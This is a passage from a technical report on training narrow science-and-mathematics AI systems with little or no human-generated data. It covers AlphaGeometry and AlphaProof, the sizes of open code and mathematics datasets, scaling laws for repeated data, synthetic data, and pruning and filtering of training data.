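After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an extra point. Their language model had only 151 million parameters, initialized at random, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. They tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

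| Source of extra points | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| None, engine only | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules designed by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of mathematics in English, but its suggestions increased the number of problems solved by only one, while the small model's suggestions increased it by 11. GPT-4 was given only instructions and a few examples, so more training on the task would surely have helped it. A version of AlphaGeometry trained on a fifth of the data still solved 21 problems.

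People contributed to the system in other ways. They wrote the engine's rules and chose the constructions used to build the random diagrams, including human concepts such as the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. They also translated the test problems into AlphaGeometry's language, which could express about 75% of the contest's geometry problems. These contributions didn't require the model to read English, and they contain almost nothing about how people behave. The strictest exclusion of human-generated data might allow the training examples, depending on whether it counts rules written by people as human-generated.

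Later work suggests that even AlphaGeometry's language model was not essential. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined purely symbolic deduction with an algebraic method that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. This combination solved four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, and adding the algebraic method to AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, and that choosing them by simple heuristics solved 28. The symbolic engines may differ, so the result with random points does not prove that AlphaGeometry's model learned nothing, but it makes AlphaGeometry's score much weaker evidence of what a language model can learn from synthetic data.

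### From scratch or from Gemini

DeepMind's next version, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), allows a direct comparison between two models with 3.3 billion parameters, both trained on around 300 million synthetic theorems. One started from random parameters, while the other started as a version of Gemini, Google's family of general models, that had already trained on public mathematics datasets.

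The Gemini model had a lower loss at first, but the two models' losses converged after 200 billion tokens of geometry, or about 60 tokens per parameter. The models also solved about the same number of Olympiad problems. This agrees with the code experiments, in which the early advantage from other data faded once there was enough data from the new field.

Chervonyi and colleagues also translated the geometry data into English and trained a model on it, which did as well as the model trained on the formal language. Changing the tokeniser made no difference either, unlike in the older biomedical models, whose developers worried a great deal about vocabulary.

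The Gemini model was still useful because it suggested slightly different points. The full system ran several models and search strategies at once, and each search could use facts that the others had proved. It solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 38 for the new system in the original AlphaGeometry setup. The two setups differed in several ways, so the Gemini model probably contributed fewer than four of the additional solutions. An ensemble of different models all trained from scratch might have gained as much, but Chervonyi and colleagues do not report one.

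General ability mattered more before the proof began, when ordinary mathematics had to be translated into a formal language. To automate this step, known as autoformalisation, the team translated several dozen problems into AlphaGeometry's language by hand, gave them to Gemini as examples, and asked it to translate others. With five attempts and a further call to combine them, Gemini translated 33 of 44 problems correctly. A prover that cannot do this needs a person to translate every problem.

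Geometry suits this approach unusually well. Trinh and colleagues say that using it in another field would require formal definitions, a way to generate random premises, a fast symbolic engine and a way to trace each conclusion back to the premises it needs. They note that formal versions of combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, are still at an early stage. Researchers cannot generate good random theorems about combinatorial objects until software can describe those objects.

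### Where human data enter AlphaProof

AlphaProof deals with algebra, number theory and combinatorics, where no engine can deduce most of a solution by itself. Its core network, which has 3 billion parameters, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search uses those estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend.

Human data enter at almost every stage except the checking of proofs.

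| Stage | What people or general models supplied | Gemini involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text | No |
| First fine-tuning | About 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a large Lean library | No |
| Main supply of problems | About 1 million problems in ordinary language, which became about 80 million formal ones | Yes |
| Extra problems | About 3,500 that people had formalised by hand | No |
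| Reinforcement learning | A tenth of the training examples, from Mathlib | No |
| Extra practice for a hard problem | Variants of the problem, modelled on 791 examples | Yes |
| The 2024 Olympiad | Formal statements by experts and candidate answers | For the answers |

The network is domain-restricted and made about 50 passes through its pretraining data. Those data presumably included a good deal of mathematical English, so the network would comply with a ban on general web text but not with a ban on natural language. Hubert and colleagues do not report a version without pretraining, so their results do not show how much that English contributed.

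The problems are harder to obtain without a general model. Experts formalised about 2,500 of them, and the team used these to start training a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into formal language. When a problem already had a known formal version, AlphaProof tried to prove that Gemini's translation was equivalent to it, and the translations it proved equivalent became new training examples. The finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems with one attempt at each. Producing the full problem set took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), slightly more than the main reinforcement learning.

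A wrong translation is still useful for training. If Gemini drops a condition and makes a theorem false, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it, and Lean will check the disproof. Variety and a suitable range of difficulty therefore matter much more in the problem set than accuracy, so a developer without a general model might be able to use a weaker translator trained on mathematical prose. A program might also generate statements directly, as AlphaGeometry's did, although it would have to avoid producing millions of trivial ones.

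AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on a very hard problem. Gemini writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, which yield hundreds of thousands of formal variants, and AlphaProof practises on these until it can solve the original. With 12 TPU-hours of ordinary search per problem, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of a set of past Olympiad problems outside geometry. With 500 TPU-days of practice on variants, it solved 58.3%. The second method used a thousand times as much compute as well as Gemini's ideas, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the ideas helped.

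### Silver at the 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind gave AlphaProof the five non-geometry problems from that year's Olympiad and AlphaGeometry2 the geometry problem. Experts first translated the five problems for AlphaProof into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants have.

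All three of AlphaProof's solutions also depended on a guess from a general model. The problems required finding an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property, but Lean can only check a definite statement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then worked on the rest.

This division of labour gives each side of the argument evidence against its position. The prover found difficult proofs without writing any argument in English, but it needed another system to guess what was true, and guessing from small cases and familiar patterns is a large part of informal mathematics. A narrow model that could run programs might also learn to guess, and the checker would limit the harm from its mistakes, but DeepMind's experiment did not test this.

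AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. On past Olympiads, even after practising on variants, it solved 20.3% of combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations were correct. Some of the prover's weakness may therefore come from poorer practice problems, though combinatorics may simply be harder to express and prove in Lean.

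### Plans in ordinary language

Another approach gives the prover an informal argument to follow. The best-known early version, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), starts with an informal proof, turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and uses an automated prover to fill the gaps.

For example, an informal draft of a proof that n² + n is always even might use the facts that n² + n equals n(n + 1) and that one of two consecutive integers must be even. The formal outline states each fact as a separate lemma and shows that the claim follows from them. The prover then has to prove the two small lemmas, and the checker catches any mistake in the draft.

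A good outline can reduce the number of sequences a prover has to search. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the prover considers 32 options at each one, the number that GPT-f sampled. There are 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. If the outline splits the proof into four independent lemmas of five steps each, there are only 4 × 32⁵, or about 130 million. Real provers search selectively rather than trying every sequence, but the advantage of a good outline is still large.

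AlphaProof can also outline a proof without English, by splitting a goal into parts. Training scores a proof by its longest branch, which encourages AlphaProof to choose parts of similar difficulty. But people have written far more proofs in ordinary language than in Lean, so informal text gives a model many more plans to learn from.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, both from 2025, mix explanations in ordinary language with their formal proofs. Hubert and colleagues compare the two provers' best published results with AlphaProof's on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and on part of PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest.

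| System | Writes informal explanations | miniF2F | PutnamBench, held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | Yes | 80.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Yes | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes per problem | No | 96.3% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours per problem | No | 97.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days per problem | No, but practises on Gemini's variants | 99.6% | 56.1% |

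AlphaProof was far ahead on the Putnam problems, even when it ran for two minutes per problem without variants from Gemini. So a prover could reach the best results of its time without producing explanations in words. The comparison does not show that explanations are useless, because AlphaProof was trained with a vast amount of reinforcement learning and the others may have had much less. The miniF2F scores also come from different versions of the test. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's total does not show how much of its success came from the explanations.

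### Gold at the 2025 Olympiad

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, general models overtook it without a proof checker. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits. Nobody had to translate the questions into Lean or supply candidate answers, but human graders had to check the proofs.

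*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, a formal system from the company Harmonic that combines a model trained for proof search with a separate process that reasons informally. With help from this informal reasoning, Aristotle also achieved a gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad, and Lean could check its proofs.

These results suggest that informal reasoning is the faster route, which may be what matters to a developer competing on cost, but they do not show that it is necessary. In geometry it is optional, since systems without it reached the level of an average gold medallist. Outside geometry, AlphaProof earned its silver medal without having to write informal arguments, but it had been trained on mathematical text and received problems and guesses from Gemini. It is unknown whether a prover could do as well with no human mathematical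 prose. GPT-f's smaller models gained 6 to 11 points from pretraining, which is a real benefit but far smaller than the difference between success and failure.

Translation is the exception, because a system cannot formalise an English problem without understanding English. But it needs only mathematical English, which a STEM AI could learn from textbooks under all but the strictest data exclusions. If users were willing to write their questions in Lean, the system would not need to translate them.

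### The Putnam and research problems

By early 2026 the Putnam was nearly too easy to test the newest provers. On the 12 problems of the 2025 contest, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* lists 11 solutions from Seed-Prover 1.5 and all 12 from both AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent. One contest is a much smaller test than PutnamBench, so these scores are not directly comparable with AlphaProof's 56.1%. But the problems were new, so the systems are less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

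Seed-Prover 1.5 learned during training when to call outside tools such as Lean. In AlphaProof, by contrast, a fixed search controls a model that only proposes the next tactic. General planning skills are more useful to a model that chooses when to test an idea, but these contest scores don't show how much of those skills came from ordinary text.

Informal reasoning has a larger role in research. Aristotle and AxiomProver have each formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two human experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a result about inequalities between integrals. In another project, a single mathematician guided the formalisation of a result in mathematical physics over ten days. A prover that reads only Lean would be poorly suited to such collaboration, because people explain what they want and correct misunderstandings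 as they go.

A research mathematician also has to decide which definitions to introduce and which theorems are worth proving. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of concepts, and they call understanding mathematical taste an open research question. A proof checker doesn't reward taste, because it accepts any valid proof, however dull the theorem. At present, the main record of what mathematicians find interesting is their writing to one another, much of it in ordinary language.

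## Whether scientific data suffice for a frontier-scale model

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion unique tokens of code and mathematics, or about 100 per parameter. A STEM AI meant to compete with the largest general models would be more than a hundred times bigger, so its developer might run out of scientific text long before compute.

### How many tokens a frontier run needs

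Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute C, in operations, is about 0.3D², where D is the number of training tokens, so a run needs about √(C/0.3) tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok 4's at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Scaling Laws for Code* found that 150 tokens per parameter worked better than 20 for code, which changes the formula to C ≈ 0.04D².

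| Compute | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 150 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 trillion (408 billion parameters) | 22 trillion (149 billion parameters) |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion (2 trillion parameters) | 112 trillion (745 billion parameters) |

These figures are calculations and don't describe how either company trained its model. The last column is also an extrapolation, because the ratio of 150 comes from runs with nearly 4,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The best ratio for code was still rising with compute at that scale. If the simpler of the two fitted formulas held at GPT-4's compute, the best ratio would be about 1,400 and the run would need nearly 70 trillion tokens.

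On the other hand, using 20 tokens per parameter instead of 150 raised the loss on code only slightly, so a developer who was short of code could train a larger model on less of it at a modest cost. Mathematical prose and papers probably need a ratio closer to 20 anyway. Estimates of total compute may also include reinforcement learning, which does not need a text corpus. A target of 8 trillion tokens for GPT-4's compute therefore seems fair, perhaps even a little high. (Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer models have probably used more compute.)

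### What the open collections contain

The two best-known open code collections draw on much of the same software. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes 67.5 terabytes of raw data, which the developers cut to a training set of about 3 terabytes, or over 900 billion tokens. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes RefineCode, a collection of 960 billion tokens, of which 120 billion came from The Stack v2 and most of the rest from GitHub. *Scaling Laws for Code* counts OpenCoder's code at 1.2 trillion tokens, perhaps because of a different tokeniser or version.

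The raw size of a code dataset is a poor guide to how much code there is to learn from. Huang, Cheng and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they gathered were exact copies of others.

The overlap is greater in mathematics. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched 99 snapshots of Common Crawl for mathematical pages, then added code from The Stack v2 and text written by language models. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) took page addresses from MegaMath and three other collections and extracted the text more carefully, because earlier tools had often damaged or dropped the equations. The resulting collection is therefore largely a cleaner copy of pages that other teams had already found.

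| Collection | Tokens | Contents | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2, training set | Over 900 billion | Code, notebooks, documentation, discussions | Many GitHub projects also in RefineCode |
| RefineCode | 960 billion (1.2 trillion by a later count) | Code, plus 71 billion tokens of code-related web pages | 120 billion tokens from The Stack v2 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 55 billion | Web pages, arXiv papers, mathematical code | Includes OpenWebMath |
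| MegaMath | 372 billion | 279 billion from web pages, 28 billion of code, 65 billion written by models | Code comes from The Stack v2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 billion | Web pages | Page addresses come from MegaMath and similar collections |
| ArXiv-RedPajama | 28 billion | arXiv papers | Probably many of the papers in Proof-Pile-2 |

(Token counts for the same collection also vary between papers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' figures for Proof-Pile-2, OpenWebMath and MathPile are 6% to 8% higher than those in the DeepSeekMath paper.)

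Adding these numbers together would count many pages two or three times. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a general model, combined MegaMath with material from four other open mathematics collections and removed exact duplicates. This left about 344 billion tokens, fewer than MegaMath's own reported total.

Papers add little text. Galactica's corpus included about 88 billion tokens of them, though it left out much more scientific text. With 1.2 trillion tokens of code and 344 billion of mathematics, the total is about 1.6 trillion. One pass over this text supports a compute-optimal run of about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is slightly more than Chinchilla used and about 1/26 of what GPT-4 used.

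Companies can collect more than this. According to Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math was trained on 1 trillion tokens of mathematics, and about 2.5 trillion of Intern-S1's training tokens were scientific. If these two datasets didn't overlap with each other or with the code, the total would be 4.7 trillion tokens. That assumption is generous because both figures may include repeated or synthetic text.

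Developers of general models have far more data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists four passes over 73 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math as 1.3% of the tokens in one training stage. The whole stage therefore used roughly 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

### How much of the text comes from people talking to people

Most of the mathematics is prose that people wrote to explain something. Web pages make up three quarters of MegaMath and all of Nemotron-CC-Math. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues selected the best 52 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math with a classifier that favours middle-school and high-school reasoning, so this part probably contains a lot of teaching material.

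Code collections contain conversation too. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) notes that The Stack v2 includes pull requests as well as GitHub issues, in which users report problems and developers reply. Huang, Cheng and colleagues replaced passwords, email addresses and similar details in RefineCode with placeholders. This protects individuals, but a model can still learn from the remaining text how programmers argue, apologise and persuade one another.

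A ban on all natural language would remove all the papers and nearly all the mathematics, because very little mathematics exists as formal proofs. It would leave at most about 1.1 trillion tokens of code, and fewer once the developer had deleted the comments. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only about 7 billion parameters, trained with about 1/400 of the compute used for GPT-4. A ban on all human-generated data would remove almost everything in the table.

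### What repetition buys

A developer can also train on the same text several times, as Galactica's developers did. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much the extra passes help in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, on web text. The largest model had only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

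They assume that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total value is a geometric series. A close approximation to its sum is

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful. The fitted R\* is 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

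| Passes | Value of the data (one pass = 1) | Fresh tokens that 1.6 trillion would replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 trillion |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.0 trillion |
| 8 | 6.6 | 10.6 trillion |
| 16 | 10.6 | 16.9 trillion |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 26 trillion |

Extra parameters also lose value when a model is too large for its data. Muennighoff and colleagues use the same formula for them, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4. The count starts from the model size that best suits the unique data, about 80 billion parameters for 1.6 trillion tokens. (By this law, they note, Galactica's largest model should have been much smaller.) With N′ as the effective number of parameters, the predicted loss is

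L = 521/N′^0.35 + 1488/D′^0.35 + 1.87

This formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a shortage of scientific text would harm training. The table assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeated tokens. The last column shows how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss with unlimited fresh data.

| Unique tokens | Compute used | Passes | Equivalent compute with fresh data |
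|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.6 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 26 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.7 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | Under 2 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.7 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

By this calculation, limiting a developer with GPT-4's compute to 1.6 trillion tokens would reduce capability about as much as taking away a third of the compute, which is a real handicap but probably a tolerable one. With Grok 4's compute and the same tokens, the developer would waste nearly seven eighths of the compute. Even unlimited compute could not produce a better model from those tokens than a run on fresh data with roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations. With the 4.7 trillion tokens, a developer could use much more compute effectively, if it could really collect that much data without duplicates.

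These figures extrapolate the law from models with under 9 billion parameters to ones with hundreds of billions or more. The law also assumes that extra passes never raise loss. Muennighoff and colleagues did see loss rise in some heavily repeated runs, but excluded the outliers they identified from the fit.

### Is the repetition law too optimistic?

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that repeated text loses value much sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues' law predicts. They compared runs on repeated data with runs of the same size on fresh data, mostly using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. At 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes. The law predicts 88% at that point.

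In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, the extra loss from repetition followed

ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07

where z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, and the loss is in bits per byte of text. A model of GPT-4's estimated compute, trained on 1.6 trillion unique tokens, would have a z of about 1 and an extra loss of about 0.02. The older law implies about 0.002 if a token averages 4.4 bytes. The difference matters a great deal, because an extra loss of 0.02 would cancel nearly all the benefit of using 26 times as much compute as a single pass supports.

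The truth is probably in between. Chai and Xiong's models were about a thousand times smaller than the one in this example, and in a separate experiment the harm from repeating data fell by a fifth to a third as models grew from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Chai and Xiong also trained their models without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and makes it harder for a model to memorise its data.

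Their results for code are more worrying for a STEM AI, whose data would be mostly code. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes was about four for web text and about three for GitHub code. After 12 passes, the models trained on web text were still better than after one, while those trained on code were much worse. Chai and Xiong attribute this to the greater predictability of code. Models trained on code therefore seem to need more data per parameter and to tolerate less repetition.

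How the developer repeats the data also matters. Repeating each portion several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with repeating the whole collection. Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass lowered the loss by 0.15 after 16 passes, but raised it slightly after four or fewer.

### Spending compute to save data

Developers of general-purpose models will face a similar shortage later. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, training with four times the compute requires twice the data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code and mathematical text among the kinds of data that are already especially scarce.

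Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a model less than half its size, even after they tuned the number of passes over the text. When they raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, larger models again did better.

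They then trained several models on the same text, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Combining larger models, larger ensembles and strong weight decay should, according to the fitted curves, match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so the finished system need not take much compute to run.

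If the factor of 5.17 held at 1.6 trillion tokens, the open scientific collections would be equivalent to over 8 trillion, about as many as GPT-4 required. But 1.6 trillion tokens is 8,000 times more text than the main experiment used, and the method needs enormous amounts of compute. Kim and colleagues' largest model had 7 parameters for every unique token and made 8 passes over the data. With 1.6 trillion tokens, the same recipe would need 11 trillion parameters and about 9 × 10²⁶ operations for each member of the ensemble, nearly twice Grok 4's estimated total. A developer would have to use a much milder version.

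The method also worked well on mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text outperformed a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion. But this was continued pretraining, so the models had already learned from other text.

Other recent work supports stronger weight decay. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, report that it cuts their measure of overfitting from repeated data by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier advice, including Lovelace and colleagues', is not optimal because it keeps the same training settings at every model size. The older repetition laws may therefore understate how useful scarce data can be. A STEM AI developer could use all of these techniques, since none of them adds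 new human data.

### Private code and unpublished results

Companies own a great deal of code that is not in any public collection. Closing the gap between 1.6 and 8 trillion tokens with private code alone would take more than five times the amount in RefineCode, even by the larger count. No single company is likely to have that much after removing duplicates, and rivals have little reason to share their code.

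Private code may not teach a model much that is new, either. The models in *Scaling Laws for Code* were trained only on public code, yet the best of them had a loss of about 0.25 on a company's private codebase, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 78%. The code it predicted poorly could still include the parts that matter most, such as unusual algorithms.

Unpublished laboratory results could be more valuable per token, especially the failed experiments that papers usually leave out. But both laboratory records and private code include human-generated data. Private code comes with comments and reviews, and laboratory notes record what the researchers believed and why they changed their minds.

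### Measurements and simulations

Evo 2's training data contained 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which is more data than GPT-4's compute requires if each letter counts as a token. But each letter is one of only four, so it carries at most two bits of information, and DNA does not teach a model to write programs or proofs. The scaling laws for text and code cannot be used to work out how many DNA letters are worth one token of algebra.

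A developer can always run more simulations. Simulations also keep out almost all human data, apart from the equations and the choice of what to simulate. Data may not be scarce for a model of fluids or galaxies, but a STEM AI with a broader job would still be short of text and code.

### Synthetic text

Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. The German and English model's final stage included at least 276 billion tokens of synthetic code, compared with 305 billion tokens of real code from the same source.

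Much of this data is human text that a general model has rewritten. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 79-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages that Llama 3.1 selected and rewrote. The LLM-jp developers made their own 67-billion-token version with a different model, mainly for licensing reasons. Rewriting adds little new mathematics, and the result still derives from human data.

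Some synthetic code depends less on people. Zhou and colleagues had models translate programs from other languages into Python, which a model trained only on code could probably also do. The team also generated 50 billion tokens of text mixed with code, and kept only programs that ran without errors and gave the expected results. This check needs no human judgement, but the original documents came from the web. Problems that a program generates from fixed rules, such as AlphaGeometry's theorems, are the only synthetic data that would satisfy the strictest exclusion.

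### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning is a way to use frontier-scale compute without a frontier-scale corpus. A developer could pretrain a smaller model on the available text, then use the remaining compute to have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

The extra compute does not have the same effect as more text. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, whereas a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt provides at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning is therefore more promising for skills such as theorem proving and programming than for filling gaps in a model's knowledge of chemistry.

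The answers to many questions in experimental science can't be checked automatically. Even where they can, reinforcement learning can still depend on human data if the problems come from people. AlphaProof's problems came mostly from ones that people had written, and geometry is unusual in having a good problem generator.

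## Filtering or pruning instead of training narrowly

A developer who trains only on science gives up most of the text that other developers use. Filtering and pruning are less drastic ways to keep unwanted knowledge out of a model. Filtering deletes text on some subjects from a general corpus before training, and pruning removes parts of a general model after training. Both keep most of the benefits of broad training only if the unwanted knowledge can be separated from the skills the developer wants.

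### Skills that depend on simpler skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed an artificial task in which a hard skill is made up of easier ones. Each example is a string of zeros and ones, in which the first four digits are switches and the other 64 are data. Each switch has its own four positions in the data, which the network has to discover. If only one switch is on, the right answer is whether its four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, the answer is whether their 16 positions together contain an odd or even number of ones.

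Of 40 small networks trained on a mixture of the four easy tasks and the hard one, 27 learned the hard task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within that limit, although only one in five examples in the mixture came from the hard task.

The hard task is difficult to learn directly because a partial solution doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half the answers right, the same as guessing, so training gets almost no signal of progress. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The broader data act as a curriculum because the easy tasks let a network find each set of four separately and then combine the results.

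Networks with two hidden layers, which can compute the four results in one layer and combine them in the next, learned much faster than networks with one. But even the networks with one hidden layer learned faster from the mixture than networks trained only on the hard task, so broad data also helps in ways other than letting a network combine earlier results.

This is good evidence that a narrow skill can require broader training, but only weak evidence that a model for mathematics needs to train on novels or news. Every task added to the mixture was a component of the hard one, so the comparison did not test unrelated tasks. A STEM AI developer could include school textbooks to teach the simpler skills, and Galactica's weak results in school subjects suggest that this would be worthwhile.

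Partial knowledge also helps more with most real skills than with this task. A model that knows half the rules of algebra can solve some problems and learn from the rest. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need a broad corpus of text. The research institute where two of them work goes much further in its summary of *On the creation of narrow AI*, claiming that internet text teaches "foundational skills no narrow training set can replicate". But the experiment used no internet text, and AlphaGeometry's language model learned from synthetic theorems alone to suggest useful points to construct.

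### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If broad training does turn out to be necessary, a developer could train a general model first and then extract the part that does science. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Distillation trains a small new model to imitate the probabilities that a large one gives. Pruning deletes the parts of an existing model that matter least for the chosen task. For each group of parameters g, such as all the connections of one neuron, the team computed or estimated

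s = | average loss with g − average loss without g |

on examples of the task. They deleted the groups with the lowest scores and then trained the model a little more to repair the damage.

They first tried this on images of handwritten digits, keeping only the ability to recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a general network took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

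The second test used Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's general language model with about a billion parameters, and compared the result with models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. For a given final size and amount of Python, pruning gave a substantially lower loss. But the comparison leaves out the compute Meta used for general pretraining, so it does not show that pruning takes less compute overall. They also did not adjust the training settings for each model size, and they call the finding tentative.

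For a STEM AI, pruning also has to remove what the model knows about people. The artificial task gives some reason to doubt that it can. The team trained networks on two separate families of tasks, then pruned them to keep the hard task from one family. In many cases, a little more training partly restored performance on the other family's hard task, because the networks had used the same neurons for both.

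A change to the training objective fixed this in the small networks. Before pruning, the team trained them further on the wanted task while minimising

L + λ · Σ √(Σ θ²)

The inner sum runs over the parameters θ in one group, the outer sum over all groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes whole groups towards zero unless the task needs them. Afterwards, the team could prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and further training did not bring back the unwanted one.

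The Llama results were less encouraging. After further training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, so the scoring method apparently had not identified a separate set of Python neurons. The team tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unknown how much the models forgot about people.

Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes general models capable. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to keep the scientific ones and discard the rest. If its abilities come from a single general method, it may be hard to make an equally strong narrow model.

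### Filtering whole documents

Filtering the training data avoids the need to find knowledge inside a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained general models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents on a specialised area of biology and some without. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with more scientific and instructional text in a shorter final stage.

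The team's filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The selective version sent those documents to a classifier and deleted only the ones the classifier flagged. The team repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model.

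The table gives scores on MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

| Filter, main stage / final stage | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Strict / strict | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict / selective | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
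| Selective / selective | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 57.4% |
| Selective / strict | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 56.2% |

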